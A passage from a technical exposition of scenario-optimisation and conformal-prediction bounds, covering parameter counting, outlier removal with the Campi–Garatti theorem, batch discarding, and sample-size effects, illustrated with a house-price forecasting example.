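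This rule accepts exactly the points that lie inside the fitted strip. If the candidate lies inside the original strip, refitting leaves the strip unchanged. The three support points score zero and the candidate scores less, so four scores, including the candidate's own, are at least as high as the candidate's, and the rule accepts it. If the candidate lies outside, the refitted strip stretches to reach it. The candidate becomes one of the three points on the edge, so only three scores, including its own, are as high as the candidate's, and the rule rejects it. The general theorem on conformal prediction then limits the probability of rejecting a new point to d/(N + 1).

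O'Sullivan and colleagues assume independent scores without ties. The scores in this construction violate both assumptions, because all of them depend on the same refitted strip and three are exactly zero. This doesn't undermine the result, because the conformal bound needs only exchangeable points and permits ties. O'Sullivan and colleagues also note that they could relax both assumptions for some of their results.

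Refitting with the candidate included makes this a case of full conformal prediction, which generally guarantees coverage only on average, because of the symmetry between the points. But here the conformal set coincides with the solution of a convex program, so the 2008 theorem also provides an explicit confidence, based on the limit on the number of support points.

### Interval predictor models

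The strip has the same width for every house. The interval predictor models of Campi and colleagues allow the width to vary, and they illustrate how to count parameters. Let φ be a list of n features of a house, such as its floor area and the square of its floor area. Imagine that the price is a weighted sum of the features plus an error. The weights may lie anywhere in a ball with centre c and radius r, and the error may be anything up to γ in size. The prediction interval contains every price that this recipe can produce:

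cᵀφ − (r‖φ‖ + γ) ≤ y ≤ cᵀφ + (r‖φ‖ + γ)

Here cᵀφ is the sum of the features weighted by c, and ‖φ‖ is the length of the feature vector. The vector c sets the centre of the band, γ sets the constant part of its half-width, and r sets the part that grows with ‖φ‖. The fitted parameters are the n entries of c together with r and γ, so d = n + 2.

The varying weights only define a band, and the real relation need not have this form. In an example from Campi and colleagues, the outcome equals φ(1 + |φ|), with φ between −1 and 1. The lines through the origin with slopes from 1 to 2 fill a region that contains this curve, although the curve is not one of the lines.

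The method fits the band by minimising αr + γ subject to two linear inequalities for each data point. If α is the average length of the feature vector, this objective is the average half-width. The user fixes α and the choice of features in advance, so neither counts towards d.

One experiment used 300 points generated from a noisy sine curve. With an input u and its square as features, d was 4 and the average half-width was 0.41, with visible gaps between the points and the edges of the band. Adding u³ raised d to 5 and reduced the half-width to 0.27. Under the older bound, the guaranteed coverage at β = 0.001 fell from 92% to 90%. The 2008 theorem gives 95.7% and 95.1%, so the extra parameter makes the band about a third narrower while lowering guaranteed coverage by only about half a percentage point.

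If the forecaster fits both bands to the same data and keeps the narrower one, neither value of d accounts for that choice. She can account for it by adding the two values of β, because the chance that at least one band falls short of its stated coverage is at most their sum, here 0.002. Campi and colleagues recommend this when a user compares different values of N or k, and the same reasoning applies to different sets of features.

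### Which parameters count

Campi and colleagues also offer a version in which the weights lie in an ellipsoid instead of a ball, which can require many more fitted parameters. A symmetric matrix with n(n + 1)/2 free entries describes the ellipsoid's shape, where n is the number of features. With ten features, there are 55 parameters for the shape, ten for the centre and one for γ, giving 66 in total, compared with 12 for the ball.

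The ellipsoidal program also has a variable for each data point that divides the point's prediction error into a part that γ has to cover and a part that the ellipsoid has to cover. With 1,000 sales there are 1,000 of these variables. If they counted towards d, d would exceed N and the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing.

The extra variables don't count towards the dimension, because each belongs to a single data point and none appears in the objective. One can write a sale's constraint without its extra variable, as the set of shared parameters (centre, ellipsoid and γ) for which some division of the sale's error satisfies the constraints. This set is convex because it is a projection of a convex set. The resulting program has the same optimal shared parameters and only 66 variables. If the objective penalised the extra variables, this step would fail, because each data point would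 then affect the objective as well as its own constraint.

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, prove this reduction for models of physical systems. They start from an imperfect model of a machine and add just enough uncertainty for the model to account for every recorded run, with each run treated as one data point. The parameters counted are the scaling factors that set the sizes of the uncertainty ranges.

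Their running example is a pendulum. It has five possible ranges, for the initial angle, the initial angular velocity, the torque, a disturbance to the motion and the measurement noise. The number that the program fits depends on what the model has to reproduce:

| Relation | What the model must reproduce | d | Auxiliary variables for a ten-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Each measured angle separately, as a possible value at that step | 5 | 185 |
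| Trace conformance | The whole sequence of measured angles in a single run of the model | 5 | 32 |
| Simulation conformance | Every measured step from one state to the next, with its output | 3 | 30 |

The auxiliary variables are the specific errors, disturbances and noise values that would make the model reproduce the recorded run. With 500 runs, the reachset program has 92,500 of them and the trace program has 16,000, but both have d = 5 and the same guarantee. Simulation conformance requires measurements of the full state, so each run starts from a measured angle and velocity. The ranges for these two initial values no longer need to be fitted, which reduces d to 3. For a target coverage of 95%, β is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ when d = 5 and 3 × 10⁻⁹ when d = 3.

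The number of data points, N, has to be counted just as carefully. To check simulation conformance, Lützow and colleagues split each run into single steps, which turns 500 ten-step runs into 5,000 small tests. Steps from the same run are not independent, so their method combines all the constraints from one run into a single constraint and keeps N at 500.

They tested the bounds with 2,400 fits of the pendulum model, each to between 50 and 200 simulated runs, and measured the coverage of each fit on 1,000 new runs. Coverage was below the level guaranteed with 99% confidence in only five fits, although the guarantee would have allowed about 24. The number of support points explains most of the difference. Under reachset and trace conformance it averaged between 2.2 and 2.7, although d was 5, because the optimiser set some ranges to zero. The range for the initial angular velocity was zero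 in every fit. Under simulation conformance the average was 2.8 to 2.9 out of a possible 3. A bound that uses the observed number of support points can remove some of this conservatism.

Sometimes the structure of a program shows in advance that it can't have d support points. The relevant quantity is then Helly's dimension, the largest number of support points the program can have. For certain structured problems, Zhang, Grammatico and colleagues (2016) derive bounds on it that are smaller than the number of decision variables, so these problems need fewer samples.

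A user can also reduce d by fixing more choices before calibration. Lützow and colleagues did this with data measured on a six-joint industrial robot. A separate scaling factor for every uncertainty would have made d at least 24, and with 200 runs the bound on the mean violation probability would have been about 12%. Instead, they left out some uncertainties and used two reserved trajectories to fix the relative sizes of others. This reduced d to 7 for reachset and trace conformance, with a bound on the mean of 3.5%, and to 13 for simulation conformance, with a bound of 6.5%. The drawback was that they could search for the smallest uncertainty sets only among those with the chosen proportions.

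## Allowing outliers: the cost of choosing which points to drop

The theorem for several fitted parameters requires the prediction set to contain every calibration point, so a few unusual sales can inflate the whole band. Campi and Garatti show the effect on 2,000 simulated points. They fit the narrowest strip with a cubic centre line, which has four coefficients and a width, so d = 5. They then drop points greedily to narrow it:

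| Dropped points k | Strip width | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.08 | 98.3% |
| 10 | 4.32 | 96.9% |
| 30 | 3.46 | 94.9% |
| 50 | 2.84 | 93.2% |
| 70 | 2.36 | 91.7% |
| 90 | 2.06 | 90.3% |

Dropping the first ten points, 0.5% of the data, makes the strip 29% narrower and lowers the guaranteed coverage by 1.4 percentage points. Increasing the number of dropped points from 70 to 90 lowers the guaranteed coverage by the same amount but makes the strip only 13% narrower. Each guarantee has β = 10⁻¹⁰. Campi and Garatti computed ten guarantees and added up their β values, so a user can compare all ten widths before choosing one and still have a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹.

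Dropping points also keeps a large sample from producing a needlessly large set. In the earlier example with fifteen uniform numbers, the failure probability was 3.5% and the mean violation probability was 6.25%. With 552 points and k = 93, the failure probability is about the same, but the mean violation probability is 17%, much closer to the 20% the user tolerates. A set containing all 552 points would leave out only 0.2% of the distribution on average.

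### Dropping by lot and dropping by choice

Suppose the forecaster fits a strip with a cubic centre line to her 1,000 sales, so d = 5. Before looking at any prices, she deletes ten sales at random. The other 990 are still a random sample, so the theorem for k = 0 applies with N = 990 and gives β = B(4; 990, 0.05), or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. But random deletion will rarely remove the sales that widen the strip.

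If she deletes the ten sales whose removal narrows the strip most, the remaining 990 are no longer a random sample. The deleted sales showed how far prices can stray from the centre line, so without them the market looks more predictable than it is. A valid guarantee has to account for this selection.

Cannon (2017) proposes a randomised way of selecting samples as a compromise, and shows that it allows tighter confidence bounds than optimal or greedy discarding. The same bounds apply to a two-stage procedure that first solves a program and then counts how many additional sampled constraints the solution violates.

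### The sampling-and-discarding theorem

The 2011 theorem of Campi and Garatti covers any rule for choosing the k points. For a convex program with d parameters, it gives:

β = (k + d − 1 choose k) · B(k + d − 1; N, ε)

In the binomial sum, each dropped point has the same effect as one more fitted parameter. The binomial coefficient in front of the sum, called the combinatorial factor, weakens the guarantee to account for the free choice of outliers.

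As before, the calibration points must be independent and k must be fixed in advance. Every program with finitely many of the constraints must have exactly one solution, and the parameter values that satisfy those constraints must form a set with a nonempty interior. The final set must also exclude all k dropped points with probability one.

For the forecaster's cubic strip with N = 1,000, ε = 0.05, d = 5 and k = 10, the upper limit of the sum is 14. B(14; 1000, 0.05) is 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the factor is (14 choose 10) = 1,001, so β is 9.4 × 10⁻⁷, about one in a million. That is still far more confidence than most uses need. At β = 0.001 she could guarantee 95.9% coverage.

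### Proof

Start with one group of k calibration points, picked by their numbering before the data arrive. Fit the set to the other N − k points and let v be its violation probability. Since the choice of group didn't depend on the data, the N − k points are an ordinary sample, and the 2008 theorem of Campi and Garatti applies to them. For a fully supported program, it gives v the density:

d · (N − k choose d) · vᵈ⁻¹(1 − v)ᴺ⁻ᵏ⁻ᵈ

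The k points in the group played no part in the fit. Each falls outside the fitted set with probability v, independently of the others, so they all do with probability vᵏ. The group causes a failure if all k points fall outside and v exceeds ε:

P(group fails) = ∫ vᵏ · d · (N − k choose d) · vᵈ⁻¹(1 − v)ᴺ⁻ᵏ⁻ᵈ dv, integrated from ε to 1

If the program is not fully supported, v tends to be smaller than this density implies. Because vᵏ increases with v, the integral is then an upper bound.

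The powers of v combine to vᵏ⁺ᵈ⁻¹(1 − v)ᴺ⁻ᵏ⁻ᵈ. Apart from its constant, this is the density of the violation probability for a program that has k + d parameters and keeps all N points. That density has the constant (k + d) · (N choose k + d), and its integral from ε to 1 is B(k + d − 1; N, ε). Correcting for the different constants gives:

P(group fails) = [d · (N − k choose d)] / [(k + d) · (N choose k + d)] · B(k + d − 1; N, ε)

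The forecaster's rule picks its group after seeing the data. Whichever group it picks, her final set can have a violation probability above ε only if that group fails. The probability of this is at most the sum over all (N choose k) groups, so the whole coefficient of the binomial sum becomes:

(N choose k) · d · (N − k choose d) / [(k + d) · (N choose k + d)]

To simplify it, count the ways to pick k outliers and d support points from N points. One can pick the outliers first and then the support points, or pick all k + d points together and then decide which k are the outliers. Hence (N choose k)(N − k choose d) = (N choose k + d)(k + d choose k), and the coefficient reduces to:

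d/(k + d) · (k + d choose k) = (k + d − 1 choose k)

Requiring all k dropped points to fall outside the set keeps the sum over groups small enough to be useful. There are 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten sales from 1,000. Multiplying that number by the failure probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ for a fixed group gives nearly eight million, which is useless as a bound on a probability. But a set with a violation probability of 5% leaves out ten given sales only about once in 10¹³ cases, which reduces the total to 10⁻⁶.

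### What the factor counts

When d = 1, the factor is (k choose k) = 1, and the theorem reduces to the result for one calibrated threshold, β = B(k; N, ε). With one threshold, the only k points that can lie outside a set fitted to the others are those with the largest scores. The forecaster has no choice about which points to drop, so the bound needs no correction for that choice.

With more parameters, there are several candidates. If k = 1 and d = 3, she can drop any one of the strip's three support points, and the factor is 3. In general, a fully supported program has (k + d − 1 choose k) solutions that each leave out exactly k calibration points, so the factor is the number of sets a removal rule can choose from.

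Campi and Garatti use this count to show how much anyone could improve the theorem. For a fully supported program, the sum over groups is the average number of bad candidates, meaning those with a violation probability above ε. That average equals the factor times the binomial sum. The number of bad candidates never exceeds the factor, so the probability that at least one candidate is bad is at least B(k + d − 1; N, ε). A rule that always picks the candidate with the largest violation probability therefore fails with at least this probability.

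So in the example with d = 5 and k = 10, the failure probability under the worst possible rule lies between 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 9.4 × 10⁻⁷. Campi and Garatti wrote in 2011 that nobody knew the exact value. Constructing the worst rule requires knowing the distribution of the data. The forecaster doesn't know it, so her own rule may well fail less often than the theorem's upper bound.

Because the binomial sum changes so quickly with ε, even a huge factor has a moderate effect on the guaranteed coverage. For the strip around 2,000 points with k = 90, the factor is about three million. Without it, the bound on the violation probability would be about 8.4% instead of 9.7%. The effect on the number of outliers is larger. The following table shows how many the forecaster can drop from 1,000 sales with ε = 0.05 and β ≤ 0.001:

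| d | Largest k under the theorem | Factor at that k | Largest k if the factor were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 1 | 29 |
| 3 | 19 | 210 | 27 |
| 5 | 14 | 3,060 | 25 |
| 10 | 8 | 24,310 | 20 |
| 20 | 2 | 210 | 10 |

By the lower bound, no theorem that covers every removal rule and every convex program can allow more outliers than the last column lists.

Campi and Garatti also give an explicit formula for a permissible k:

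k ≤ εN − d + 1 − √(2εN · ln((εN)ᵈ⁻¹/β))

This formula is convenient but allows fewer outliers than necessary. For the cases in the table, it allows 23 outliers when d = 1 and 9 when d = 3, and its right-hand side is negative when d = 5. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* used this formula to adjust one threshold with N = 1,047, ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹, and dropped six points. Solving the binomial sum numerically would have allowed 15.

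### A dropped point that ends up inside the set

The proof counts only groups whose k points all lie outside the final set. A removal rule can break this condition. Suppose the forecaster drops a sale on the upper edge of her strip, and the strip narrows and tilts. When she drops a second sale, the strip may tilt back far enough to contain the first one again, so that only one of the two dropped sales lies outside it.

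Campi and Garatti recommend checking after each fit, as part of the rule, whether every dropped point lies outside the fitted set. If one doesn't, the rule may remove another point. They require the condition to hold only "almost surely" because some samples make it impossible to satisfy. For instance, if all N points coincide, no fitted set can contain some and leave out others.

An extension of the same proof covers a user who skips the test. Restoring a dropped point that lies inside the final set doesn't change the solution, since the solution already satisfies that point's constraint. The final set is therefore also the solution for a smaller group of j outliers, all of them outside. Adding up the failure probabilities for every j from 0 to k gives:

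β = Σ (j + d − 1 choose j) · B(j + d − 1; N, ε), summed over j = 0, 1, …, k

For the forecaster's cubic strip, this raises β from 9.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. So a returning point weakens the guarantee only slightly, although it wastes one of her ten outliers.

### Three ways to search for outliers

Trying all 2.6 × 10²³ groups is infeasible. Lützow and colleagues describe three practical methods for choosing which points to drop in zono-conformal prediction, where the fitted parameters are scaling factors for the uncertainties in a model. Two of them use boundary points. A data point is a boundary point if an arbitrarily small reduction in some nonzero scaling factor would push it out of its prediction set.

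Tree search starts from the solution that contains every point. For each boundary point, it creates a branch, drops that point and solves the program again. After k rounds, each branch ends in a program with k dropped points, and the program with the smallest objective gives the best k points to drop. If each program has five boundary points, ten rounds produce 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, final programs. Many are duplicates, because the same ten points can be dropped in different orders.

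Identifying the boundary points also takes time. Lützow and colleagues note that the 2009 work on interval predictor models found them by removing each data point in turn and checking whether the objective fell. This method requires solving a new program for every data point and can miss boundary points in degenerate problems. Lützow and colleagues instead solve a single linear program that computes each data point's slack, and the points with zero slack are the boundary points.

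Greedy search keeps only the best branch in each round. With five boundary points and ten rounds, it solves about 50 programs to compare the branches. It can miss the best group of points to drop, because removing two points together may shrink the set much more than removing either one alone. If two neighbouring sales both lie far above the rest, dropping one barely narrows the strip, so greedy search may never drop either.

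The third method includes the choice of outliers in the optimisation problem. It uses a mixed-integer linear program with an additional variable for each data point, equal to 1 if the set must contain the point and 0 if it may leave it out. A further constraint allows at most k of these variables to be 0. The solver finds the optimal scaling factors and outliers together. The worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of 0–1 variables, although solvers are often much faster.

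Lützow and colleagues compared the methods on four regression data sets, with at most 300 calibration points each. Tree search and the mixed-integer program both found the optimum, but tree search was slower and feasible only for small k. Greedy search, their default, was slightly faster than the mixed-integer program and nearly optimal. A simpler method, which drops the k points with the largest prediction errors, was the fastest but gave noticeably worse objective values. It does not account for the shape of the set, so it can drop a point that a wide part of the set would have contained anyway.

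The theorem permits all of these methods because its proof adds up the failure probabilities of every group, so the bound holds however the user chooses one. Given the same N, k, d and ε, all the methods have the same β. The forecaster could pick the outliers by eye, or run all three searches and keep the narrowest strip, since that is also a rule for choosing k points. She doesn't need to add the β values, as she did when comparing bands with different features, because here all the candidates come from the same program.

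An optimal search has one additional guarantee. Campi and Garatti compare its result with the best set that someone who knew the distribution could choose. For the forecaster's straight strip, with d = 3 and k = 19, there is a probability of at least 99.6% that the optimal search gives a strip that covers at least 95% of the market and is no wider than the narrowest strip covering 99% of it. That ideal 99% strip leaves out about ten of her 1,000 sales on average, and more than 19 only 0.3% of the time. If it leaves out 19 or fewer, she could have dropped those sales herself, so dropping the best group of 19 gives a strip at least as narrow. By the theorem, there is a further 0.04% risk that her strip covers less than 95%. Greedy search doesn't have this guarantee because it may not find the best group.

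### The mean violation probability

If the factor is carried over to the mean, the result is poor. For general removal rules, O'Sullivan and colleagues give the bound:

E[V] ≤ (k + d − 1 choose k) · (k + d)/(N + 1)

For N = 1,000, d = 5 and k = 10, this bound on the mean violation probability is 1,001 × 15/1,001 = 15, which is uninformative because the mean can't exceed 1. The bound is so large because it integrates the 2011 formula over all ε, including small values where the formula gives more than 1. Capping the formula at 1 before integrating reduces the bound to about 3.1%.

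Calafiore proves a bound without the factor for removal rules that satisfy a stability assumption:

E[V] ≤ (k + d)/(N + 1)

In the example the bound is 15/1001, or 1.5%. The proof extends the earlier argument for k = 0 by running the whole procedure, including the choice of outliers, on the calibration data plus the new point. If the new point is neither one of the k dropped points nor one of the d points that determine the final set, then by the stability assumption the original N points give the same set without it. That set contains the new point, because the larger run kept its constraint. A new point can therefore fall outside only if the larger run drops it or uses it to determine the set. At most k + d of the N + 1 points are dropped or determine the set, so the bound follows by the same symmetry as before.

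Calafiore's argument works whenever a small group of retained points determines the solution, even if the program isn't convex. But it bounds only the average violation probability. Applying Markov's inequality to the 1.5% bound gives β = 0.3 at ε = 0.05, compared with β = 10⁻⁶ from the 2011 theorem.

The stability assumption requires that removing a point that is neither dropped nor decisive leaves the solution unchanged, even though the rule then chooses its outliers again. Calafiore warns that this is "not automatic for arbitrary removal heuristics", and an optimal choice of outliers can violate it.

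Suppose the forecaster ignores floor area and wants the shortest price interval that contains all but one of her sales, so d = 2 and k = 1. Most prices range from €200,000 to €250,000, with sales at both figures. The other three sales are at €130,000, €320,000 and €330,000. Dropping the cheapest sale leaves an interval from €200,000 to €330,000, which is €130,000 long. Dropping the most expensive would leave one €190,000 long, so she drops the cheapest. The sale at €320,000 is kept and lies strictly inside the interval.

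If that sale is removed from the data, dropping the cheapest sale still gives a length of €130,000, but dropping the most expensive one now gives an interval from €130,000 to €250,000, with a length of €120,000. The most expensive sale is now the best outlier to drop, and the new interval excludes the sale at €320,000, even though that sale had no visible role in the full data. Greedy search makes the same choices, because with k = 1 it is identical to the optimal search.

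For some distributions, this makes the bound itself false. If prices are uniform, the gaps between calibration prices and the two end gaps again have a mean share of 1/(N + 1) each. The shortest interval leaves out the two end gaps and the larger of the two gaps next to them. That larger gap has a mean of 1.5/(N + 1), so the mean violation probability is 3.5/(N + 1), above the 3/(N + 1) the formula gives. When prices are uniform, the shortest interval also has the lowest coverage, so the forecaster's sensible rule makes the same choice as the worst possible rule.

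The program in this example is convex and has a unique solution, so the assumption fails because of the removal rule. A rule that always drops the k most expensive sales would satisfy it, as does dropping the k largest scores when there is only one threshold. O'Sullivan and colleagues also obtain (k + d)/(N + 1) for fully supported programs with any number of parameters. Their rule removes the support points d at a time, which also avoids the factor in β.

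## Removing points in batches to avoid the combinatorial factor

The 2011 theorem includes a combinatorial factor because it lets the user drop any k points. Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2020) proved in *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* that the factor is unnecessary if the user instead follows a specific rule that removes points d at a time.

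### The procedure

The number of allowed outliers k must be a multiple of d, and the user fixes it in advance. She then proceeds as follows:

1. Number the calibration points in any order before looking at them.
2. Solve the program with all the points and find its support points.
3. Remove all the support points. If there are fewer than d, also remove the lowest-numbered of the other points until the batch contains d.
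4. Solve the program again with the points that are left, and repeat until k points are gone. The last solution gives the prediction set.

For the forecaster's strip with a cubic centre line, d = 5. With k = 10, she solves three programs. Five sales hold the first strip in place, so she deletes them and fits a second strip. She then deletes the five sales that hold the second strip in place and fits a third, which is her prediction set.

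The top-up in step 3 matters for shapes such as the smallest disk, which sometimes has only two support points. The third point in the batch is then the lowest-numbered remaining point, even if it lies in the middle of the disk. Deleting it doesn't shrink the disk, but the proof requires every batch to have the same size. The guarantee holds for any numbering, although the final set may depend on the numbering.

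For this procedure the failure probability is at most:

β = B(k + d − 1; N, ε)

In the running example, with N = 1,000, ε = 0.05, d = 5 and k = 10, β is B(14; 1000, 0.05), or 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Under free choice it was 9.4 × 10⁻⁷, which is 1,001 times as large. If the forecaster accepts β = 0.001, she can guarantee 97.0% coverage instead of 95.9%.

She can also use the difference to drop more sales. With β ≤ 0.001, she can drop 25 instead of 14 when d = 5, and 20 instead of 8 when d = 10. The 25 and 20 are the limits given earlier for a factor of 1, and they happen to be whole numbers of batches. When d = 20, that limit is 10, which is less than one batch, so she can't drop any sales, although free choice allows two. Removing whole batches is less restrictive with larger samples. For N = 40,000, ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, Romao and colleagues calculate that their bound permits 1.18 times as many outliers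 as the 2011 theorem when d = 10, about twice as many when d = 120 and 3.6 times as many when d = 360.

### Why this rule needs no factor

Following a fixed rule isn't enough to avoid the combinatorial factor. Greedy search follows a fixed rule, since the data determine every removal. But it compares candidate strips, and the result can depend on a sale that ends up well inside the final strip, as it did with the €320,000 sale in the earlier price interval example. So the dropped points and the final support points aren't always enough to reproduce a greedy run.

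Under the batch rule, the ten sales that the forecaster dropped and the five that support her final strip are enough to reproduce that strip. If she runs the procedure on those 15 alone, the first strip is the same as before because its five support points are among them. The first batch is therefore the same, and so are the second strip, the second batch and the third strip. Romao and colleagues call such a group a compression set and show that, with probability one, no other group of k + d points has this property.

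The proof for k = 0 sorted samples into classes by which d points were the support points. The same argument works here with the k + d points of the compression set. Each sample belongs to exactly one class, and the classes are equally likely. A sample belongs to a given class exactly when its other points lie inside every strip that the procedure fits to the k + d points, because a point outside any of these strips would change the run.

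Let v be the probability that a new point falls outside at least one of those strips. The earlier moment calculation gives v the distribution function vᵏ⁺ᵈ. The chance that v exceeds ε in the full sample is then exactly B(k + d − 1; N, ε). Romao and colleagues take this last step from a 2015 theorem by Margellos, Prandini and Lygeros on unique compression sets.

The factor disappears because each sample has only one run and contributes once, instead of once for every bad candidate strip.

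A new sale outside the final strip is outside at least one strip in the run, so the violation probability of the final strip is at most v. This proves the bound and also means that it covers all the strips in the run at once. The forecaster can set k = 25, fit six strips and choose whichever she likes after seeing their widths. She doesn't have to add up a separate β for each strip, because β = B(29; 1000, 0.05), or 0.0007, covers all six.

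Unlike the 2011 theorem, the proof doesn't require the dropped points to lie outside the final set. If the strip tilts back and includes a sale she deleted earlier, the guarantee still holds without any check or correction.

### The assumptions, and when the bound is exact

O'Sullivan and colleagues state the bound only for fully supported programs. They do so to keep their exposition short, since the one-threshold program to which they apply it is fully supported. The original paper has a separate theorem for the wider class of nondegenerate programs, and Lützow and colleagues rely on that version in multi-variable conformal prediction, which uses this removal rule. The conditions for the inequality are:

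- The calibration points are independent draws from one distribution, and N is larger than k + d.
- The objective and the constraints are convex.
- The program has exactly one solution for any selection of the points. A convex tie-break rule can ensure this if there would otherwise be several.
- Every program in the run is nondegenerate with probability one.

The proof uses nondegeneracy twice, to ensure that the support points reproduce the solution at each stage and that a new point has zero probability of coinciding with a dropped point. The proof needs the second property because it counts the dropped points as covered. Identical flats sold at identical prices would violate this property.

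For the bound to hold with equality, two stronger conditions are sufficient. Every program in the run must be fully supported, and the points must satisfy a violation condition. Take any support point at any stage, and remove it together with all the earlier batches. A set fitted to any d of the points that are left must then exclude it. The coverage follows an exact law in this case:

coverage ~ Beta(N − k − d + 1, k + d)

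For N = 1,000, d = 5 and k = 10, this is Beta(986, 15), with a mean of 98.5% and a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points.

The shortest interval around a set of numbers satisfies both conditions when the numbers have a continuous distribution. In this case d = 2, and each batch consists of the smallest and largest remaining numbers. After k/2 batches, the interval leaves out k/2 + 1 of the N + 1 gaps at each end, or k + 2 in total. Its failure probability is therefore exactly B(k + 1; N, ε), by the argument that gave Wilks's tolerance limits. Romao and colleagues reach the same result by a longer calculation for uniform numbers. Campi and Garatti had derived this value only as a lower bound for the worst removal rule, but the batch rule attains it for the interval without any knowledge of the distribution.

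The forecaster's strip generally doesn't satisfy the violation condition. A later strip is narrower but may have a different slope, so for very small or very large houses it can extend beyond an earlier one. A new sale of such a house can then fall outside the first strip but inside the last. That sale counts towards v but not towards the violation probability, so the real coverage tends to be better than it would be under the Beta law. Romao and colleagues offer no general way to check the violation condition, but the inequality holds even if a user can't verify it.

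### The price of working in batches

The batch rule removes every support point, including those whose removal gains little. Suppose the forecaster ignores floor area and fits the shortest price interval, and her records include ten villas that cost far more than everything else. Under free choice, she sets k = 10 and removes the villas, which gives a combinatorial factor of only 11 and β = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Under the batch rule, she must also remove the cheapest remaining house each time she removes a villa, so k = 10 removes only five villas. Removing all ten requires k = 20, which raises β to 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. The 2011 theorem is the better choice when d is small and the unusual points are all on one side.

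Romao and colleagues compared their rule with greedy search on a simulated planning problem. A manufacturer makes one product at ten sites and wants to maximise output without running out of resources, whose use per unit is uncertain. The problem has ten decision variables and 2,000 sampled conditions, and β is 10⁻⁶. At ε = 0.08, the batch rule allowed enough additional removals to improve the objective by about 4%. At ε = 0.03, the formula permitted 18 removals, but the batch rule could use only ten, and greedy search found a better plan. At ε = 0.02 or below, the batch rule couldn't remove a single batch. These figures come from one simulated data set, and Romao and colleagues say the comparison depends on the problem.

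The batch rule requires much less computation than greedy search. Removing 100 points when d = 10 requires solving 11 programs with the batch rule and 1,101 with greedy search.

Removing only part of the last batch might avoid the restriction to multiples of d. A first attempt, *Tight sampling and discarding bounds for scenario programs* (2021), proved a tight bound for a restricted class of programs. *Probabilistic feasibility guarantees for convex scenario programs* (Romao, Margellos and Papachristodoulou, 2023) then allowed any k for fully supported programs. In the last round, the user removes only as many support points as needed to reach k in total, starting with the lowest-numbered. The resulting bound is the binomial sum with k rounded up to the next multiple of d.

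The rounding is needed because a partial batch leaves some support points in place. These points may or may not support the next solution, so the number of points needed to reproduce the run varies from sample to sample. With d = 5, dropping 11 sales therefore has the same guarantee as dropping 15, β = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The paper notes that there is little reason to stop at 11.

They also report that the rounded bound was better than the 2011 theorem in every case they compared. However, one of those cases had N = 200, d = 120 and k = 4, where the rounded bound does not apply because their theorem needs at least 240 points. The rounded bound can also be worse where it does apply. With N = 1,000, ε = 0.05, d = 20 and k = 2, it treats k as 20 and gives β = 0.06, while the 2011 theorem gives 0.0004.

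### Bounds without nondegeneracy

Nondegeneracy excludes distributions in which some data points have positive probability, and nobody can check it when the distribution is unknown. Berger (2025), in *Improved Compression-Based PAC Bounds for General Scenario Decision Making*, considers what remains without it. He doesn't require convexity either, or that the dropped points lie outside the final set. His bounds need three properties of the method that fits the set to the kept points:

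- The order of the points doesn't matter.
- Adding a point that is already inside the set doesn't change the set.
- Some group of at most d points always reproduces the solution.

He reviews an earlier bound of this kind by Margellos, Prandini and Lygeros. Pick d points in advance and fit the set to them. The other N − d points are fresh, so the chance that at most k of them fall outside a set with a violation probability above ε is at most B(k; N − d, ε). Adding up over all the groups of d points that might determine the final set gives:

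β = (N choose d) · B(k; N − d, ε)

Berger's new bound adds up over the groups of dropped points instead. For one fixed group, N − k points remain. Pick d of them as the determining points and add others to make m points in total. The chance that the chosen d determine the solution for those m is 1/(m choose d), after an adjustment that makes the determining group unique. The N − k − m points that are left must all fall inside the set. If the set is bad, this has probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ⁻ᵐ. Multiplying by the number of ways to choose the dropped points and the determining points, and taking the best m, gives:

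β = (N choose k) · (N − k choose d) · min over m of (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ⁻ᵐ/(m choose d)

Here m runs from d to N − k.

In the running example with d = 5 and k = 10, neither formula guarantees anything at ε = 0.05. The older one gives 28 and Berger's gives 4 × 10⁸. Both become useful when the forecaster accepts a lower coverage. For N = 1,000 and β = 0.001, the guaranteed coverage is:

| Bound | d = 5, k = 10 | d = 20, k = 2 |
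|---|---|---|
| Batch removal | 97.0% | 93.8% (k counted as 20) |
| Free choice, 2011 theorem | 95.9% | 95.1% |
| Margellos, Prandini and Lygeros | 93.8% | 89.3% |
| Berger | 92.3% | 93.8% |

The second column is consistent with Berger's observation that his bound improves on the older one roughly when d is larger than k. His formula contains the number of possible groups of dropped points, which grows quickly with k. In the 2011 theorem, the condition that every dropped point falls outside the set offsets this growth, but Berger's bound does not use that condition.

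For convex programs, the 2008 theorem gives a better bound than Berger's, and it doesn't assume nondegeneracy either. The sum it gave earlier for the running example, nearly eight million, is about a fiftieth of Berger's figure. Berger's result is more useful for nonconvex programs, to which the 2008 theorem doesn't apply.

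## Sample size: how fast the failure probability falls

All the main guarantees bound β by the binomial sum B(m; N, ε) with m = k + d − 1, multiplied by the combinatorial factor when the outliers are chosen freely. A forecaster who has not yet bought her sales records can solve these bounds for N to find how many she needs. The answer depends on whether m stays fixed or grows with N.

### A fixed number of parameters and outliers

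Taking (1 − ε)ᴺ out of the binomial sum leaves a polynomial in N of degree m. For the straight strip with no outliers, m is 2, and with ε = 0.05 the sum becomes:

B(2; N, 0.05) = 0.95ᴺ · (1 + N/19 + N(N − 1)/722)

When N doubles from 500 to 1,000, the polynomial grows about fourfold, while the power of 0.95 shrinks by a factor of more than 10¹¹. The exponential term therefore soon dominates for any fixed k and d.

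One extra data point has a simple effect. To have at most m successes in N + 1 trials, there must be at most m in the first N, and if there are exactly m, the last trial must fail. Hence:

B(m; N + 1, ε) = B(m; N, ε) − ε · P(exactly m successes in N trials)

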